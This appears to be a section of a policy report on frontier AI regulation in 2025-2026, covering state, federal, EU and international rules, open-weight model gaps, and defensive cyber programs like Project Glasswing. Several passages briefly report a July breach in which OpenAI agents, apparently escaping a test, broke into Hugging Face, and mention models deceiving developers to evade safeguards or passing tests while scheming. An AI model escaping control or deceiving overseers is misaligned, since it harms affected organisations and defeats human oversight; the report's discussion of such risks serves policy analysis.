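Of the companies' voluntary commitments, publishing a safety framework has come furthest toward being a binding rule. By the time California passed SB 53 in September 2025 to require such frameworks, the leading American companies had all published one, so they could hardly claim that doing so was impossible. New York's RAISE Act followed, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement, which a code of practice explains in detail.

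| Rule | Who has the main duties | What they must do with a framework | From when | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Companies with revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Publish it and follow it | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
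| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Write it, follow it and send it to the EU's AI Office | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California also requires a public report with each new frontier model and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Companies have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York gives companies 72 hours and is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

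The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Companies that sign the code can use it as a recognized way to show that they obey the Act, and those that refuse must show it another way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code asks companies to publish a summary of their framework only where the public needs it to reduce the risk. Mistral could therefore meet its European duty without publishing the framework it promised at Seoul.

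All three rules leave the company to write most of its own framework. SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break the promises in its framework, but it sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. SB 53 had been in force for under eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause even if other companies didn't. The law allowed this as long as Anthropic published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

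For a company that brings in $60 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California, or about nine minutes' revenue. Suppose that obeying a rule would delay a model and cost this company $300 million. The European fine would deter the company if it thought it had more than a 1 in 6 chance of paying the full amount. In California, it could commit 100 violations, pay the maximum for each and still save $200 million, although it would also face the publicity.

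### What each kind of rule could stop

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by also requiring an outside audit. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its framework or that a safeguard doesn't work, but a bad audit result doesn't by itself keep a model off the market.

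Preventing the release of an unsafe model requires someone with the power to block it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test a model that poses systemic risk, demand changes, and restrict or recall it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so it will usually act after the release.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system closer to the American one for certifying aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. A government agency or government-licensed private organizations could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those four dangers, and with protections against political favoritism.

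Amodei explained that Anthropic had supported only transparency laws before his June 2026 proposal because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. He thought legislators might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. By the time of the proposal, he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, and he worried that governments were at least a year behind.

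A power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach a month later, because the breach involved an unreleased model. California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report it. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

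| Power | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A company quietly ignoring its own published rules | A company whose published rules are weak |
| Mandatory audit | Safeguards that exist only on paper | A company that reads the audit and releases the model anyway |
| Blocking a release | A dangerous product reaching customers | An escape or theft before release |
| Halting development or internal use | A dangerous training run or internal system | Dangers that the authority hears about too late |

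Even the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Congress drafted in response to the breach, has this gap. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill's penalties are much larger than California's, at up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

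### Congress at the end of 2026

No federal law yet requires any of this. The FRONTIER Act has come closest to bipartisan support. It began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They split the draft into 11 bills to suit House committees and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

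The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to checks by licensed private verifiers. The government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Including internal use is important because the July breach happened at that stage. But an official who must wait until a catastrophe is imminent may have only hours to act. Even Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification and supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

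The two sponsors then disagreed about state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum standard that would override only weaker state laws. She also added disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version by December 4.

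Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before release, with voluntary incident reporting. By mid-September, senators from both parties were discussing a stronger draft. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft included a power to block unsafe models but would have overridden state AI laws.

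Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further still by requiring a company to get a license before it can release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act with Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft from two Democrats and a Republican.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Licensed private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
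| Binding safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes, set by the government |
| Limits on the pace of AI progress | No | No | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | None confirmed | None | One |

All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Hashim's main objection to it is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

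It also shows how quickly legislators can copy a practice. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators on September 12. The next day, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for legislation requiring independent monitors at every company. By early December, a bipartisan draft proposed putting government evaluators inside the companies, although nobody yet knew how well the arrangement worked.

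Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. So a strong bill depends on either Trump's consent or many Republicans voting against him. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On other subjects the parties are further apart, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

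### The White House accord

Trump's alternative is for the companies to police themselves. On September 29, 2026, he and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign.

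Each company promised four layers of control.

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

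The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who measure different things.

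On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which Reuters reported from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
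| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The promise about the board is the weakest of the four, although it should be the easiest to keep because it requires only one meeting.

The accord still lets outsiders check whether each company has named an auditor by February. Legislators who want to turn the four layers into law will also be able to say that six of the largest companies have already agreed to them. Frontier developers in other countries aren't part of the accord.

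American officials also have more power over releases than the accord suggests. Trump's executive order of June 2 created a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to a model up to 30 days before other outside partners, and ruled out mandatory licensing. Yet that summer the administration intervened twice to restrict or delay models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In Anthropic's case it used export controls, which it lifted at the end of June. Companies can't plan for decisions like these because there is no public standard for what a model has to pass. A licensing law that set one could restrain officials as well as developers.

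### Paris, Washington and Beijing

National rules generally apply only within a country's borders, so several governments have tried to agree on common ones. On November 9, 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists four civil-society groups and ten companies that also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face.

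The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agreed to develop common technical standards. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. xAI isn't on the list either. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the first signatories.

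The French announcement included no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In that respect it resembles the Seoul commitments of 2024, which many companies broke without penalty, but it includes fewer of the most important companies and countries. Its most useful feature may be a planned public directory of test results, because readers could see which companies had submitted to testing.

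The United States and China have a separate arrangement. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported on September 25 that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

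An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped American model attacked Chinese hospitals, for example, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and help to stop it. But the channel wouldn't limit what either country builds. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of very fast AI progress and to prepare ways to check each other's compliance.

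Much of the technology for verifying compliance still needs to be developed. IFP recommends test sites for AI hardware, prize competitions, at least one fully verifiable data center, and a consortium of government and industry to prototype the technology. Intelligence agencies would also improve their ability to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. If governments wait until they want a treaty to start this work, they may have to negotiate one that nobody can verify.

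Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose another option for countries without leading AI companies. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would join EU members in letting AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes their proposal, made ahead of a summit in Geneva in June 2027. A company that refused would lose many customers. But it could comply for the models it sells and still run more dangerous ones internally, so this approach has the same gap as a power to block releases.

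### Proposals to halt development everywhere

Some people think all these measures are too weak. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require governments to monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would have to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would eventually let someone build a dangerous system below the limit.

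Its supporters think one company's restraint does little if others carry on, and that an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. They also doubt that testing can make superintelligence safe, since a scheming system could pass every test. If they are right, a licensing agency would have no safe model to approve, and the only useful rule would be one that stops everyone.

Similar ideas have entered American politics. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. In December 2026, Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. This argument is more modest than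 the treaty's, and people who expect regulation to work eventually could accept it.

Opponents range from people who deny the danger to people who are planning for it. Trump calls the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). IFP takes the danger seriously but warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. It also notes that nobody knows how much progress will speed up once AI does most AI research.

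IFP prefers a conditional rule. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and a company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to safety work or useful applications. AI capabilities might still advance much faster than they do now. IFP fears that if governments don't prepare anything like this, a frightened public will demand something cruder after an accident, such as a ban on data centers.

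This applies the if-then idea from Anthropic's 2023 policy on a national scale, and it has the same weakness, because a company may not know when it has reached a threshold, or may not want to admit it. A government threshold is an improvement only if someone outside the company decides whether the company has reached it.

A halt requires much less judgment of this kind, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. But it requires far more political will, and by December 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government had shown any interest in one. Supporters of a halt reply that AI companies use this lack of interest as an excuse. They argue that if every developer calls powerful AI inevitable, none of them has to take responsibility for building it, even though governments could still stop them.

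### How companies influence the rules

Companies that ask for regulation also try to shape it, and their public position can differ from what they say about a particular bill. The clearest case is Anthropic's response to the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then listed the company's concerns. He thought that key definitions were unclear, that developers might get no chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state acted, that 72 hours was too little time to report an incident, and that the state could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. He said such fines were a real risk to smaller companies.

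Alex Bores, the bill's author, answered that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on the computing power for their models, so startups had nothing to fear. Courts rarely impose maximum fines for minor violations. Financial companies in New York already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks, and the first report could be short. He thought a right to correct violations before any penalty would have made the law nearly ineffective.

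Bores was more convincing about small companies, because none could afford to train such a model. Clark's complaint about definitions was more reasonable, since many trivial reports could hide a serious one. Critics of Anthropic argued more broadly that the company was objecting to a fairly modest bill, even though one of its main reasons for being at the frontier was that it could push for good regulation from there.

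Before the law was final, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The changes also replaced the test based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. A year after Clark's criticism, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass the RAISE Act. Both statements can be true if the company came to support the weaker version, but anyone who knows only Amodei's statement will misjudge Anthropic's influence.

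In 2024, Anthropic initially opposed California's SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, and gave it lukewarm support after amendments. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

Companies and their executives also spend money on politics. Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for its June proposal on testing. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include Brockman, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. The accord commits companies to some of the same things as the laws Bores had championed.

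Trump finds it suspicious that AI leaders are asking for regulation. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". One answer is that the rules they propose wouldn't bankrupt them. Axios points out that a complicated certification process would be much harder for startups than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But a rule that suits large companies can still make their models safer, just as airlines benefit from safety rules that also protect passengers.

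A company's position on state laws is a better guide to its intentions than its general support for regulation. Clark wanted "a single rule for the country". A company could sincerely want that because 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. It could also want a weak federal law to override stronger state ones, as early versions of the FRONTIER Act might have done if states had later passed tougher laws. A company that supports a federal minimum that states can exceed can claim much more credibly to want real limits.

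### How failure shows

Some rules give companies duties that no agency is equipped to check. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't give it a laboratory to check companies' accounts. At the federal level, IFP thinks the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs at least $84 million a year. If Congress gives the center new duties without the money, companies will in practice keep examining themselves.

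A strict rule can become a formality if the agency enforcing it is understaffed. Under a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a powerful model before release, and could take another 30. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Suppose six companies each submit a model every two months. If each review takes 60 days, the agency will always have about six in progress. With staff for only three at a time, it would have to let half the models through unexamined or review all of them badly.

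Years without a penalty could mean that every company complies, but they probably mean that nobody is checking if journalists keep finding incidents that regulators hadn't heard about. Another warning sign is that companies' frameworks get shorter and vaguer after a law makes them enforceable. A definition that leaves out internal models is also a warning sign, because a company can then obey every rule about its products while its most dangerous system is still in the laboratory, where the rules don't apply.

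## Protecting society from developers outside the agreement

Laws and agreements bind only the developers that a government can reach or that choose to take part. Even if all those developers kept their promises, other people could still obtain dangerous AI. Some developers never join. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. Others publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models and remove the safeguards. Thieves can copy a company's private weights, and a government can run its own project in secret. How well society withstands such systems depends heavily on how long defenders have to prepare before outsiders catch up.

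### How far behind open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which it would have been roughly level with the world's best. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5, so on a simple comparison the open model was at least five months behind.

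Epoch's own comparison was more generous to open models because the scores are uncertain. It counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of calculations with resampled test results. If Epoch had required a higher score, the average gap would have been six months. Both figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Companies with closed models also don't release some of their best models, so Epoch can't score them.

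The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it found that these models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had few such networks to test on, and none were defended. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they looked. The results can't be extended to other dangers, such as biological weapons.

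AISI couldn't say whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had jumped well beyond its predecessors' in April. About four months later, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model that came close. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Independent results deserve more weight because Anthropic was testing a competitor's model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch's separate hacking index and put GLM-5.3 further behind than Anthropic's test did.

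The gap can look much wider when testers measure skill instead of time. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% at building attacks, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. When the best models improve quickly, a few months are enough to create a gap that large. But an attacker may not need the best model. The testing company Vals tested models on simulated company networks, where a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

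Stealing a model's weights removes the gap altogether. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 320 gigabytes. A thief with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a closed model of that size in about 43 minutes. If the company lets only 1 gigabyte a day leave the servers that hold the weights, the same theft takes 320 days, and staff have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. These limits help less against an insider who can change them, and RAND doesn't think companies can currently keep out the most capable states. Rivals can also copy some of a model's skills without its weights by training their own model on its answers (distillation).

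### Giving defenders a head start

Defensive deployment means using advanced AI to protect society against dangerous AI. Defensive deployment of a model that is unusually good at hacking has four steps.

1. The developer keeps the model off the market once tests show what it can do.
2. People who maintain important software get access before anyone else.
3. They use the model to find flaws, then repair them and persuade users to install the repairs.
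4. The developer releases the model widely, with safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic started the best-documented program of this kind, Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026. The company withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June it invited about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

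The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and other important software. In a single release, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws the model had found, and it wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Most of the 271 were minor. Buntz (2026) notes in *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* that only three warranted their own entries in the public register of software flaws.

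Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The figures in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) show where the work slowed down.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model thought it had found a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People had checked the finding | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
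| Anthropic had told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had repaired it, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that Anthropic sent at maintainers' request before anyone had checked them. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust data it wouldn't release in detail.

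In its May update, Anthropic attributed the small number of repairs partly to timing, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period. That period has now passed for the spring's reports. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by May 22, of which 97 had known repairs, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). By November 2, the totals were 5,087 and 629, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The share with known repairs doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without them tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the average rate since May, roughly three repairs a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the actual backlog is probably smaller.

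Large companies coped much better. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 big American firms in Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. He used public records of software flaws, which partly answers Schneier's complaint about Anthropic's data. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed them as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had specialized in those firms' code found 57% fewer flaws there and moved on to other companies' software, so firms without access also benefited. The size of the increase in disclosures depends on the comparison group, and it is only about 40% when the comparison is with 26 large non-Chinese firms, according to a summary of the study on Mediafax's page.

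Mosk also found that the share of flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Much of that drop comes from the increase in disclosures. If a company discloses twice as many flaws and attackers use the same number as before, the share halves. In Mosk's comparison with the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws attackers used didn't change. His study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that anyone suffered fewer attacks. He could see when companies issued fixes but not when users installed them.

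That last delay has become more dangerous, because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox, and in about 12 hours it turned eight of them into working attacks. The first took less than an hour, although users had waited 18 days for that fix to reach them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. By the autumn, an open model could do much the same. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that users hadn't yet received, for roughly $1,000 each. The same approach failed against Chrome after Epoch spent about $100,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Defenders who update slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

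OpenAI also has a staged program, called Daybreak. On November 5 it announced GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for finding flaws and developing fixes, and offered it first to a small group of Daybreak customers. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and dealt with 948 issues for about $1,270 each. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays one account in which OpenAI built attacks for 948 confirmed flaws and another in which it prepared repairs for 948 potential ones. If OpenAI sent finished repairs, it spared maintainers some of the work that had overwhelmed them in Glasswing.

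Z.ai applied the same idea over a much shorter period. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, then published them for anyone to use. Two weeks is enough for a few urgent repairs, but most of the flaws such a model finds will still be unfixed when its weights are published.

### A time budget

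Suppose open models match a new closed model four months after its developer finishes it. The developer spends one month on safety testing, gives defenders restricted access for the next two, and then releases the model widely, one month before the open models arrive. Defenders can't start repairing a flaw until they get the model at the end of the first month, so a repair that takes six months finishes at the end of the seventh. During the last three months of the repair, anyone can download a model capable of finding the flaw.

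The table applies the same calculation to other gaps and repair times. Two weeks is the average Anthropic gave for patching a serious flaw, three months is about the most that researchers usually wait before publishing one, and six months might be realistic for a hospital that has to replace old equipment.

| When outsiders have an equal model | Two-week repair | Three-month repair | Six-month repair |
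|---|---|---|---|
| At once, through theft | Exposed for 1.5 months | Exposed for 4 months | Exposed for 7 months |
| After 4 months | 2.5 months to spare | Just in time | Exposed for 3 months |
| After 7 months | 5.5 months to spare | 3 months to spare | Just in time |

These calculations optimistically assume that defenders find every flaw on their first day with the model. They may also underestimate how long defenders have, because Epoch and AISI measure the gap from a closed model's release, and any testing before release gives defenders extra time. The developer can extend the restrictions on its own model, but that doesn't delay the open one. Defenders can finish very slow repairs in time only if they start before the dangerous model exists. Hospitals and power companies, for example, can replace equipment that no longer receives updates, or require a second proof of identity at login,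 without Mythos Preview.

Defenders can lose the time they had if only the leading companies slow down, even though pacing seems an obvious way to gain more. Suppose the leaders would reach the next dangerous capability in six months, and open developers would reach it four months later.

| Who cuts their speed by half | Leaders reach it | Open developers reach it | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
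| Nobody | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Leaders only | Month 12 | Month 10 | None |
| Leaders and open developers | Month 12 | Month 20 | 8 months |

When only the leaders slow down, the public still gets an open model in month 10, and no defender has had an early look at it. When leaders and open developers both slow down, even the six-month repair is ready with a month to spare. To keep the original four-month head start, open developers would have to slow to about 63% of their usual speed. Part of that slowdown might happen without an agreement, since open developers learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on answers from the leaders' models. Leaders who plan to slow down should find out how much open developers depend on them before counting on this effect.

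### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for preparing society to absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, and that efforts to keep it in a few hands will probably fail. They also doubt that a model can reliably prevent misuse by itself, because it can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. They would put more of the defense where the email arrives, in spam filters and browsers.

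Critics answer that attackers adapt faster than institutions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October 2026, emergency security teams struggled to keep up with a wave of critical flaws in widely used software.

Defenders of open models reply that the same tools are available to both sides. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing flaws that already existed. Mozilla thinks software contains a limited number of flaws, so making them easier to find eventually favors defenders. This is plausible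 for a browser that updates itself but much less so for a pandemic, because a software repair can reach a billion machines in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop and people have to agree to take it. Resilience also requires people to survive the first disaster and learn from it, and those who fear a loss of control doubt that they could.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to plans that keep dangerous AI with a few trusted companies because, if everyone depends on those companies for protection, one mistake or abuse of power affects everyone. In Glasswing, a mild case, Anthropic alone decided who could secure their software first. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on Daybreak's defensive tier leave them worse equipped than criminals who use open models without safeguards. A developer could reduce this danger by letting a public body choose the defenders by published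 criteria, with a fixed date for widening access. For now, open models end a company's monopoly within months. That short gap worries defenders, but it also limits the power of any company that protects them.

### Deterrence between states

A four-month head start offers little protection if a hostile government is building superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, propose that rival states deter one another through what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state appears to be seeking permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with physical attacks on its data centers. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep any state from trying. The three also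 want governments to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, because they don't expect deterrence to work on people who have no data centers to attack.

The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Missile silos are easy to recognize, but a data center that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a weapon. A government could attack a harmless project, or wait too long because the dangerous progress came from a better method that satellites couldn't detect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states can lower the risk by agreeing beforehand on which projects are intolerable, building large data centers far from cities and allowing some inspections. These measures would help, but they require a good deal of trust, which the two sides lack.

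Deterrence also works only while every side is vulnerable. If one state learns to disable its rivals' projects and uses its best AI to protect its own data centers, it can stop everyone else and continue alone. Programs like Glasswing could accidentally contribute to this, because the security fixes that protect hospitals also make a rival's data center harder to sabotage quietly.

### Control of computing hardware

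Governments can also try to stop outsiders from building powerful AI systems. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a large data center is hard to hide, so chips are easier to track than ideas or software. A government could ban chip exports to certain buyers, require chips to transmit their location, or require a license for large clusters.

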